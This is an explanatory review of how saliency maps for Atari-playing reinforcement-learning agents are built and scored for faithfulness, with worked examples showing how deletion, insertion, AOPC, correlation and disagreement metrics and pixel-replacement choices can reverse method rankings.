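# How reliable are faithfulness metrics for saliency maps, and can published rankings for reinforcement-learning agents be trusted?

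## Saliency maps of game-playing agents and how their faithfulness is scored

A saliency map shows which parts of an input mattered to a neural network's output. For an image, it gives each pixel a number, usually displayed as a heat map over the picture. Researchers first developed saliency maps for image classifiers and later applied them to agents that learn to play video games by reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error with the game score as feedback.

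A saliency method is the procedure that produces these numbers. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that different methods give different maps for the same image and output, so anyone who wants to use a map must first decide which to believe. Faithfulness metrics are formulas meant to settle that choice by scoring how well a map matches what the network responds to. Published rankings of saliency methods for game-playing agents already depend on these metrics. Huber, Limmer and André (2022) compared five methods on four games in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, and a second benchmark, XRL-Bench, ranks methods with four metrics.

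### The agent and its Q-values

The agent usually tested is the deep Q-network, or DQN, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained on seven Atari 2600 games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). They turned each colour frame grey, shrank it and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels, then stacked the last four frames, since a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. The input is therefore 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. Convolutional layers, which scan the frames for local patterns, feed a fully connected layer, and the network ends in one output per legal action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still includes code for a slightly larger version, in which the agent takes the action with the largest output, apart from occasional random moves for exploration.

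Each output is a Q-value: the agent's estimate of the future reward from taking that action in the present state. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A Q-value mixes how good the situation is with how good the action is, so it does not measure the agent's confidence in an action the way a classifier's probability does. The advantage removes the situation's contribution by subtracting the state value V(s), the expected reward from that state under the agent's own policy: A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

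If an agent always takes the action with the largest Q-value, the state's value equals that Q-value. The advantage of the chosen action is then always zero, and a saliency map of it would be blank. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) built a network that estimates value and advantage in separate streams, and subtracted the mean advantage over all actions from each one. They chose the mean because it made training more stable, even though the result differs from the true advantage by a constant. Huber and colleagues score saliency maps with the same estimate, the Q-value minus the mean Q-value over all actions.

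Suppose an agent in a maze game has three actions with Q-values 10.2, 10.0 and 9.8. It takes the first, whose estimated advantage is 0.2. Hiding a piece of fruit worth 3 points that the agent could reach equally well by any route lowers all three Q-values by 3. The chosen action's Q-value drops to 7.2, but its advantage stays at 0.2. The fruit therefore affects the agent's estimate of future reward but not its choice of action. Wang and colleagues found this difference in an agent trained on the driving game Enduro. Saliency maps of the value stream highlighted the road, the horizon where new cars appear, and the score. Maps of the advantage stream showed little until a car was directly in front.

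### How the methods build a map

The output to be explained, f(x), is usually the chosen action's Q-value. The simplest method takes the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how much a tiny change in pixel i would change the output. One backward pass through the network gives the whole map. But the gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, so if the output has levelled off, an essential pixel can have a gradient near zero.

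Integrated Gradients deals with this levelling-off by adding up gradients along a straight path from a baseline image b, often black, to the real input:

score of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

SHAP approximates the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In a saliency map, the players are pixels. A pixel's Shapley value is the change in the output when that pixel is switched on, averaged over every order in which the pixels could be switched on one at a time. With 28,224 inputs, there are too many orders to try them all, so the variants of SHAP take shortcuts. DeepSHAP, for instance, builds on DeepLIFT, an earlier method that passes contributions backward through the network. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), SHAP and LIME (described below) both came to game-playing agents from work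 on classifiers.

Perturbation methods change part of the input and record how the output changes, so they need no access to the network's internals. Occlusion Sensitivity slides a small patch of one colour, such as black, across the frame and scores the pixels under it by the drop in output, f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the frame x with the patch in place.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, objected that a flat patch adds colours and edges of its own. Their method, now usually called Noise Sensitivity, blurs a small region instead, and scores it by the squared change across all the action outputs:

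S = ½ ‖π(x) − π(x′)‖²

where π(x) is the list of outputs, one per action. They designed it for actor-critic agents, which have a separate output for the state value, and drew a separate map for that output. A DQN has no such output. Huber and colleagues therefore put the full list of Q-values in place of π, and a pixel that shifts every Q-value together gets a high score.

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, regard that as a defect. Their example is a chess position in which White wins by trapping a rook and a queen with a bishop move. White's own queen has no part in the tactic, but removing her from the board changes the value of the position so much that the older methods mark her as important. Their remedy, SARFA, works in three steps:

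1. Turn the Q-values into shares that sum to 1 with the softmax function, P(a) = exp(Q(a)) / Σ exp(Q), and let Δp be the fall in the chosen action's share after the perturbation.
2. Compute the shares again among the other actions only. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ, between these shares before and after, and set K = 1/(1 + D).
3. Take the harmonic mean of the two, S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp), which is low if either one is low.

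The maze agent shows how much the choice of formula matters when we compare hiding the fruit with hiding a pellet just ahead. Hiding the pellet lowers only the chosen action's Q-value, by 1. We assume that blurring and blackening have the same effect on the Q-values, to isolate the effect of the formulas.

| Method | Score for the fruit | Score for the pellet |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | 3.0 | 1.0 |
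| Noise Sensitivity | 13.5 | 0.5 |
| SARFA | 0 | 0.34 |

The methods use different scales, so scores can only be compared within a row. SARFA ranks the pellet highest and the other two rank the fruit highest, a difference that is not due to arithmetical error.

RISE, from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hides many regions at once. It draws N random masks, each of which keeps some parts of the image and darkens the rest, and runs the network on every masked image. A pixel's score is the average output, weighted by how visible the pixel was:

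S(i) = (1/(pN)) × Σₖ f(x ⊙ Mₖ) · Mₖ(i)

Here Mₖ is the k-th mask, ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and p is the average visibility of a pixel. The method creates each mask by smoothly enlarging a coarse grid, because flipping single pixels independently can produce erratic outputs.

LIME hides random combinations of superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour. It then fits a simple model, commonly a linear regression, to predict the network's output from which superpixels are visible. Samples closer to the original image get more weight in the fit. Each superpixel's coefficient is its saliency score, so all pixels within a superpixel share one value.

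### Faithful and plausible maps

A faithful map assigns high scores to the features that drive the network's output and low scores to the rest. Some papers call this fidelity. A plausible map is one people find convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns against conflating the two, arguing that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case because people will act on it.

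Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a faithful map will highlight the road, and an evaluation that compares the map with a human-drawn box around the car will wrongly penalise it. An unfaithful map can just as easily be judged good. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran an ordinary edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, over some photographs and got pictures strikingly similar to the output of several saliency methods.

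The same worry applies to some of the evidence for SARFA. Puri and colleagues had three strong chess players mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA's maps matched those marks better than earlier methods' maps did. Huber and colleagues object that this measures agreement with human reasoning. The chess engine Stockfish chose the moves, and it may have chosen them for other reasons.

The true importance of each pixel is unknown, at least for networks of realistic size. Faithfulness metrics therefore test a map indirectly, by removing the pixels it ranks highly and checking whether the network's output changes.

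### Deletion and insertion on four pixels

Deletion and insertion, as Petsiuk and colleagues defined them, are the best-known metrics of this kind. In a simple example, an image has four lit pixels, A, B, C and D, and a network's output is the sum of 0.4 if A is lit, 0.1 if B is lit, and 0.5 if C and D are both lit. The output is 1.0 for the full image and 0 for an all-black one. One saliency method ranks the pixels A, C, D, B (Map 1), and another ranks them C, A, D, B (Map 2).

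Deletion removes pixels, here by turning them black, starting with those the map ranks as most important. For Map 1, removing A lowers the output from 1.0 to 0.6. Removing C then lowers it to 0.1, because D contributes nothing without C. Removing D changes nothing, and removing B lowers the output to 0. Insertion starts from the black image and restores pixels in the same order. For Map 1, restoring A raises the output to 0.4, restoring C has no effect until D is also restored, restoring D raises the output to 0.9, and restoring B returns it to 1.0.

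| Pixels removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, Map 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Deletion, Map 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.300 |
| Insertion, Map 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.550 |
| Insertion, Map 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.450 |

The last column gives the area under each curve. Each step covers a quarter of the pixels, so it adds a quarter of the average output at its two endpoints. For Map 1 under deletion, the total is 0.25 × (0.8 + 0.35 + 0.1 + 0.05) = 0.325. A good map should make the output drop early under deletion and rise early under insertion, so a smaller area is better for deletion and a larger area is better for insertion.

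Deletion therefore favours Map 2 and insertion favours Map 1, because of pixel C. Removing C from the intact image lowers the network's output by 0.5, more than removing any other pixel except its partner D, but adding C to a black image does not raise the output. Whether C or A is more important depends on whether one starts from the intact image or the black one, and defining importance as "what the network responds to" does not determine which start to use.

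For an agent, the vertical axis can show the chosen action's Q-value or its advantage, and the fruit example shows that these can give very different curves. Some researchers measure task performance instead of the network's outputs. They remove the supposedly critical features and check how much worse the agent performs. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes this practice as common.

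### AOPC and the correlation metric

The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is older than deletion and closely related to it. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, defined it as the average fall in output over L removal steps:

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) × Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k = 0 to L, averaged over all images

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k removals. When the most relevant pixels are removed first, a large AOPC indicates a good map. If the least relevant pixels are removed first instead, the removals should leave the output nearly intact for as long as possible, so a small AOPC is good. If removed pixels take the same values as insertion's blank starting image, the least-relevant-first curve is the insertion curve read backwards. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency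 Map Comparison* (2021) leaves out deletion and insertion because the two removal orders can be converted into them.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, used a different metric. It removes one feature at a time, restoring each before removing the next, and then computes the correlation between the drops in output and the map's scores. Tomsett and colleagues' version for images uses the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the drops rise in a straight line with the scores. In the four-pixel image, the drops are 0.4 for A, 0.1 for B, and 0.5 each for C and D. If each map scores its pixels 4, 3, 2 and 1, from most to least important, the correlation is 0.61 for Map 1 and 0.75 for Map 2.

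| Metric | Better when | Map 1 | Map 2 | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | low | 0.325 | 0.300 | Map 2 |
| Insertion | high | 0.550 | 0.450 | Map 1 |
| AOPC, most relevant first | high | 0.64 | 0.66 | Map 2 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | low | 0.46 | 0.54 | Map 1 |
| Correlation | high | 0.61 | 0.75 | Map 2 |

The correlation metric never removes two pixels together, so it cannot detect that removing D has no effect once C is gone. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola were wary of applying it to image networks, where "removing" a pixel means painting it black or an average colour. They preferred it for their own kind of model, where a feature can be removed cleanly by setting its coefficient to zero.

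### Rank correlation and the randomization check

Saliency scores come in different units, so comparisons between maps often use only the order of the pixels. Spearman's rank correlation does this. Give each pixel its rank in both maps, let d be the difference between its two ranks, and, provided there are no ties, compute

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

In Maps 1 and 2, A and C swap first and second place, so their ranks each differ by 1, and the other two pixels keep their ranks. So Σd² = 2, n = 4, and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. The same formula can compare two rankings of saliency methods. This one swap was enough to make the five metrics above disagree, even though a ρ of 0.8 suggests close agreement.

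Adebayo and colleagues used rank correlation and other similarity measures in a test that removes no pixels. Their parameter-randomization check replaces the trained weights of a network's output layer with random numbers, recomputes the saliency map, and compares it with the original. It then randomizes the next layer down as well, and continues until no trained weights remain. A map that depends on what the network learned should change a great deal, and plain gradient maps did. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed, which makes them useless for finding out what the network has learned. The check remains in use, for instance in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). It can rule a method out but cannot show that its maps are faithful, because a method could respond to every weight in the network and still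 put the pixels in the wrong order. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result also depends on the task. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed on tasks designed to remove confounding factors, so the check gave no reason to prefer either on those tasks.

### Three kinds of disagreement

Saliency methods can disagree about which features matter. In the four-pixel image, blackening one pixel at a time gives C and D 0.5 each, ahead of A at 0.4. The Shapley value splits the joint 0.5 between C and D, so each gets 0.25 and A ranks first. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. This kind of disagreement doesn't involve a metric, and it can arise even if every method works as designed.

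A single metric can also rank the methods differently from one input to the next. In a second image, D is dark from the start, so C is now worth nothing. If the two methods produce the same orders as before, the deletion areas become 0.14 for the order A, C, D, B and 0.24 for C, A, D, B, which reverses the ranking. The choice of what colour a removed pixel becomes and how many pixels to remove at each step can have a similar effect, and Tomsett and colleagues found little consistency in the literature on how to calculate these metrics. An average over a thousand frames hides such reversals, which matter to anyone deciding whether to trust the map of one particular frame.

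Finally, two metrics can disagree about the same maps on the same inputs, as deletion and insertion did above, and this happens with real methods too. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that RISE does especially well on insertion while the paper's own method leads on deletion, and attributes the difference to how spread out the maps are. Deletion tests the network close to the original image, which suits sharp maps. Insertion starts from a black image, far from the original, where a diffuse map helps by bringing in secondary evidence early. The paper concludes that deletion, the metric on which its own method leads, is the better test.

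## Measuring how far saliency methods disagree about which features matter

Measuring how far two saliency maps of the same decision disagree does not require a faithfulness metric. The result shows how much a conclusion about the agent depends on the choice of saliency method, but not which map is right.

### Comparing two maps of one frame

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists what they count as a disagreement between two explanations. All but one said that the raw scores of different methods are not comparable. Most look instead at which features come out on top, in what order, and whether each one pushes the output up or down. The paper turns these habits into formulas. Three of them use only the k features with the largest scores in each map, ignoring signs when picking the k:

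- Feature agreement is the share of the k features that appear in both lists.
- Rank agreement is the share that appear in both lists at the same position.
- Sign agreement is the share that appear in both lists with the same sign.

A stricter version, signed rank agreement, requires the same position and sign. To compare whole rankings, the paper uses Spearman's rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, the share of feature pairs that both maps rank in the same order.

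Suppose two methods score six objects in one frame of the maze game. A positive score means the object raises the chosen action's Q-value.

| Object | Map 1 score | Map 1 rank | Map 2 score | Map 2 rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost | −0.50 | 1 | +0.20 | 4 |
| Pellet | +0.40 | 2 | +0.30 | 3 |
| Fruit | +0.30 | 3 | +0.40 | 2 |
| Player | +0.20 | 4 | +0.50 | 1 |
| Wall | +0.10 | 5 | +0.05 | 6 |
| Lives counter | +0.05 | 6 | +0.10 | 5 |

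With k = 4, both lists contain the ghost, the pellet, the fruit and the player, so feature agreement is 1. No object holds the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 0. The ghost has opposite signs in the two maps, so sign agreement is 0.75. The squared rank differences add up to 22, which gives ρ = 1 − 132/210 = 0.37. The two maps rank 8 of the 15 pairs of objects in the same order, a proportion of 0.53.

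Feature agreement in this example depends heavily on k. It is 0 for k = 1 and k = 2, 0.67 for k = 3, 1 for k = 4 and 0.8 for k = 5, so someone could report full agreement or none by choosing k = 4 or k = 2. Ranking the objects by signed score instead of absolute size also changes the result, moving the ghost to last place in Map 1 and raising ρ to 0.54.

Two random orderings of n features share k/n of their top k on average, so feature agreement here has a chance level of 0.67. Rank correlation has a chance level of 0 for any n.

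### How much disagreement Krishna and colleagues found

Krishna and colleagues applied these formulas to four data sets. Two were tables. COMPAS has 7 features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and German Credit has 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network on each table. For the other two data sets, they explained a recurrent network's classifications of news sentences and a convolutional network's classifications of 1,449 photographs.

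The researchers compared LIME, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP, Gradient × Input and SmoothGrad. KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP that fits a weighted linear model to masked inputs. Gradient × Input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. For the methods that rely on sampling, the researchers added samples until the scores settled or used far more than the recommended number, so sampling noise probably explains little of the disagreement they found.

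For the neural network on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on some defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but the researchers compared the top five features (k = 5) out of only seven. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three features, so the score could not fall below 0.6, and random maps would average 0.71.

On the news sentences, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. These low scores overstate the disagreement. If two maps order their top features identically, except that one puts the last feature first, every feature's position differs and rank agreement is 0. Rank correlation on the same maps was higher, at 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods and 0.2 to 0.4 for KernelSHAP.

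The strongest and weakest agreement both occurred on photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored superpixels, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001, or essentially none. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the scored units may explain the difference. But the two pairs also use different methods, and LIME and KernelSHAP are closely related, so the experiment can't separate the effect of unit size from the effect of method.

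### What practitioners do when methods conflict

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of explanations for the COMPAS neural network. For each pair of methods, the researchers chose the defendant for whom the two explanations correlated best. Even so, participants answered 68% of the time that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

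Participants then said which explanation they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time when it was one of the two, and Gradient × Input only 7% of the time. The most common reason, given in 33% of answers, was that one method had better theory behind it or a more recent paper. In 32% of answers, participants said that one explanation fitted their intuition better, which tests plausibility, not faithfulness. In another 23%, they said that LIME and SHAP are the methods to use for tabular data.

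Fourteen participants said they encounter such conflicts in their daily work. Seven follow a personal rule of thumb, such as using a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software. Five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two would use a faithfulness metric. The paper's headline figure, that 86% use arbitrary heuristics or do not know what to do, comes from 12 of these 14 people. With so few people, the exact percentage means little, but it is striking that only two mentioned faithfulness metrics, which researchers designed for this purpose.

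### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still find moderate agreement. *MCIR* (2026) introduces a feature-importance method and compares it with LOCO, which scores a feature by how much predictions worsen without it. Over ten runs on simulated house-energy data, the new method's mean rank correlation was 0.57 with LOCO and 0.59 with a regional version of LOCO. The paper cautions that these numbers do not measure correctness, because the methods have different targets.

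Its top-4 scores, 0.56 and 0.67, are not directly comparable with Krishna and colleagues' feature agreement because they use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both lists, not by k. Two lists of four that share three features score 0.75 on feature agreement and 0.60 on the Jaccard index. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) cites Krishna and colleagues for the Jaccard index, although their formula divides by k. It compares five methods by their top 20 words and ignores signs, so two methods can count as agreeing on a word even if one treats it as evidence for a diagnosis and the other as evidence against it.

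Researchers also draw opposite conclusions from such scores. *XALIGN* (2026), a tool for viewing explanations side by side, treats agreement across methods as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. *CID* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2025) compares its new method with existing ones, partly by feature agreement, and presents it as offering a complementary perspective. If high agreement is taken as a sign of robustness and low agreement as a sign of a complementary perspective, no score could count against a method.

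Some disagreement comes from the models being explained rather than the saliency methods. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that models with matching predictions can receive different attributions. The same could happen with two agents that play equally well, so a comparison of saliency methods has to use the same trained network throughout.

### Maps of game-playing agents

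Researchers have measured very little of this disagreement on reinforcement-learning agents. In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) applied six gradient-based methods to agents playing Breakout and Seaquest, but compared the maps by eye and reported no agreement scores. They describe large differences. In Seaquest, a submarine game, Guided Backpropagation marked most of the important features, while Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from the activity of a convolutional layer, missed the oxygen bar and the display of collected divers. The researchers' own variant of Grad-CAM showed the ball and paddle in Breakout most clearly of the six, but produced no visible highlights in an entire video of their best Seaquest agent.

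They preferred Guided Backpropagation because its highlights were stable from frame to frame and covered most of the features they considered important, which is a judgement of plausibility. Researchers in this field rely heavily on such judgements. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) found that 11 papers used saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents' behaviour.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues come closest to measuring this disagreement in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They added up the saliency within each object, such as the ball or the paddle, and tracked each object's share during training. Their main method was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output backward through the network and divides it among the neurons at each layer. They repeated key analyses with the gradient, SmoothGrad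 and a blur-based method.

The broad conclusions mostly held across methods, although the shares of saliency differed. In Breakout, all four methods showed the DQN agents relying heavily on the bricks. For two other types of agent, SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight than the other methods did. In a custom version of Pong, every method except LRP put more than 60% of its saliency on the background, and those three also gave the agent's displayed score more weight than LRP did. In a simulated button-pressing task, the gradient maps showed the same trend as LRP, but the statistical test was inconclusive.

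These results are encouraging for identifying which objects an agent relies on, but less useful for judging a benchmark that removes individual pixels. Averaging over objects and 50 inputs can hide sharp disagreement within a single frame, and Beylier and colleagues do not report rank correlations between maps of the same frame. Their maps also explain the last hidden layer rather than the Q-value of the chosen action.

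### Why two correct methods can disagree

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a general account of why methods disagree. They prove that eight popular methods all do the same kind of thing: they approximate the network f near an input x by a simple linear model g, and report g's weights as the saliency scores. In symbols,

g* = the g that minimises the expected value of ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)

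where ξ is a random alteration of the input and ℓ measures how badly g matches f on the altered input. The methods differ only in which alterations they use and what they require g to match.

| Method | Alterations of the input | What g must match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Vanishingly small noise | Slope of f |
| SmoothGrad | Larger random noise | Slope of f |
| Integrated Gradients | Fading the whole input towards black | Slope of f |
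| Occlusion | Masks that single out one feature | Output of f |
| LIME and KernelSHAP | Masks over many combinations of features, weighted differently | Output of f |

Saliency methods can disagree even on a linear function. Take f = 3x₁ + x₂ at x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 1. The gradient scores are 3 and 1, so x₁ ranks first. Gradient × Input gives 0.3 and 1, so x₂ ranks first, and Integrated Gradients from a black baseline gives the same scores. The rankings differ because a slight brightening affects the output more at x₁, while blackening affects it more at x₂. Changing the baseline can also change the ranking within a single method. If Integrated Gradients starts from mid-grey (0.5) instead of black, the scores become −1.2 and 0.5, so x₁ ranks first by magnitude and its score is now negative. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) also identifies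 the choice of baseline as a source of misinterpretation.

This matches Krishna and colleagues' tables, where the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad and Gradient × Input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly.

Han and colleagues also prove a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the largest error that the best linear approximation to the network makes anywhere in the input space. For any explanation that fits well on one set of alterations, there is another set on which its worst error is at least d. If the network is itself linear, d is 0 and the bound is trivial. The theorem also doesn't show that the second set contains alterations anyone would care about.

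In a more directly useful experiment, they explained a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features, then altered the features that each method ranked lowest, which should barely change the output. Methods did best under the kind of alteration they were built around. LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best when those features were set to zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when random noise was added instead.

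### A function that levels off

The differences are larger when an output levels off, or saturates. Suppose an agent's output depends on two enemies, a and b, and a pellet, c:

f = min(1, 0.9a + 0.4b) + 0.2c

Each variable is 1 when the object is fully visible and 0 when it is black. With all three visible, the enemies contribute 1.3 before the cap, so the output is 1.2.

| Method | a | b | c | Order |
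|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | c, then a and b tied |
| Occlusion | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | a, c, b |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.2 | a, b, c |
| Shapley value | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.2 | a, b, c |

Dimming enemy a by 1% leaves the total above the cap, so the gradient is 0. Removing a leaves only b's 0.4, so the output falls by 0.6. The Shapley value is 0.75, the average of the 0.9 that a adds if it appears before b and the 0.6 it adds if it appears after. Integrated Gradients brightens all three objects together, and the enemies reach the cap at 77% brightness, so a's score is 0.9 × 0.77 = 0.69.

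All four methods give the pellet 0.2, because its effect does not depend on the enemies. *GRANITE* (2026) builds on this fact, attributing disagreement to how methods handle feature interactions and correlated features. It divides the input space into regions where interactions and correlations have little influence, and the methods agree much more closely within those regions.

### Wrong maps or different questions

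Disagreement between saliency maps may mean that at least one map is wrong. Krishna and colleagues lean towards this view, suggesting that a complex model makes the true explanation harder to find, so methods produce "differently false explanations". But in their own results, the gradient and Gradient × Input also disagreed strongly on a logistic regression, which is about as simple as a model can be. This is evidence against complexity as a general explanation for disagreement.

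The maps may also disagree because they measure different things. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that asking which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because each method makes its own assumptions about what importance means. The saturated function supports their argument, since all four rows of the table are correct calculations.

But the defence that disagreeing methods answer different questions does not cover every case. If two programs are meant to compute Shapley values for the same output, with the same baseline and the same way of removing features, and their results differ, at least one is wrong. Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT also do not fit Han and colleagues' scheme, so anyone applying the defence to those methods would have to say what different question each one answers.

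We can tell the two cases apart by turning each map into a prediction about the network's output and then running the network to test it. A gradient of 0 for the enemy predicts that dimming it slightly changes nothing, and an occlusion score of 0.6 predicts that the output falls by 0.6 when the enemy disappears. Both predictions hold, so neither map is wrong. If the gradient map had given a score of 0.5, dimming the enemy slightly would have shown that the map was wrong.

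A ranking of saliency methods only makes sense once someone has said what the maps are for. The gradient, though correct, badly misleads a developer who wants to know how the output would change without enemy a. With agents, the developer must also decide whether the map should explain the Q-value or only the choice of action. Occlusion Sensitivity and SARFA disagreed about the fruit in the maze game because they differ on this point.

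### Why agreement is not evidence of faithfulness

Agreement between saliency methods doesn't show that they are right, because they can share a blind spot. For example, the saturated function can be changed to f = min(1, a + b) + 0.2c, so that either enemy is enough on its own to reach the cap. The gradient and occlusion then both give each enemy a score of 0. Occlusion does so because when one enemy is removed, the other still keeps the first term at 1. The two maps are identical even though the methods are quite different. But removing both enemies cuts the output from 1.2 to 0.2, so it would be badly wrong to conclude from the agreement that the agent ignores its enemies.

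Counting how many methods agree is also misleading when some are near-copies of each other. *XALIGN* compares TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME, but TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP are both meant to compute Shapley values, so their agreement mostly confirms that the software works. Maps can also agree because they depend on the image instead of the network, as the edge detector's output did in Adebayo and colleagues' test.

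Developers can also train a network to increase agreement between explanation methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds this agreement to the training objective, which lets developers adjust its level. The resulting maps may still be accurate, since training may produce a simpler network on which the methods really do agree. But because the level of agreement then depends on a training setting, it is not independent evidence that the maps are right.

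Agreement between saliency methods is informative when the methods make different assumptions and an experiment supports their results. Beylier and colleagues found that four methods highlighted the bricks in Breakout for DQN agents. When they changed the bricks' colour, those agents' scores collapsed, while agents that paid little attention to the bricks played about as well as before.

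## Choosing how pixels are removed, and why the choice changes the ranking

The input to a DQN is always 28,224 numbers, so a deletion test has to replace every pixel it removes with some value. The replacement can leave some of the original information in the image, add false information, or produce an input unlike anything the network saw in training. Any of these can change which saliency method ranks first.

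### Black, random and white pixels on a game frame

Take a shooting game with a black background. One patch of the frame, directly above the player's gun, holds a bright enemy. Another patch, from which a second enemy could attack, is empty. Suppose the Q-value for firing is

Q = 1 + (brightness of the gun patch) − (brightness of the attack patch)

where brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. The enemy has brightness 1, so Q = 2. Replacing a patch with a shade of brightness c lowers Q by 1 − c if the patch held the enemy, and by c if it was empty.

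| Replacement | Fall in Q, enemy patch | Fall in Q, empty patch | More important patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (c = 0) | 1 | 0 | Enemy |
| Random shades (c = 0.5 on average) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tied |
| White (c = 1) | 0 | 1 | Empty |

The agent relies equally on both patches, but in a deletion test with black pixels, a map gets credit only for highlighting the enemy. Black pixels erase objects but leave empty space unchanged, so the test can't reveal that the agent depends on a gap being clear. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (*From Flexibility to Manipulation*, 2024) advise against replacing pixels with zero on black backgrounds for this reason. Random shades also remove the enemy, but they fill the empty patch with clutter that the network may treat as more enemies. Blurring leaves a fainter, wider enemy in place. Huber and colleagues tried both black and random replacement on their Atari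 agents, and Tomsett and colleagues compared mean with random colours on small photographs.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that the choice of replacement can determine which method scores best, even for a linear model. If removed pixels become zero, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and Occlusion all get the best possible deletion score. If removal means adding uniform noise, the gradient and SmoothGrad get the best possible score. The function f = 3x₁ + x₂ from the previous section shows why. Blackening x₂ changed the output more than blackening x₁, but the same noise changes the output more when added to x₁. Picard and colleagues also scored over 15 methods on more than 2,000 photographs, and the deletion ranking changed markedly with the replacement.

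### Inputs unlike the training data

Removing pixels can produce images unlike any in the network's training data, such as half-erased spaceships or patches of static. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution. If the output falls after a removal, the network may have lost information it needed, or it may be responding badly to an unfamiliar image.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect, the strangeness of the altered images, can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but networks trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still there, though a deletion test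 would have treated it as lost and counted that loss as evidence about the saliency map. The comparison doesn't show exactly how much of the drop was due to strangeness, because the new networks may rely on different pixels from the original one.

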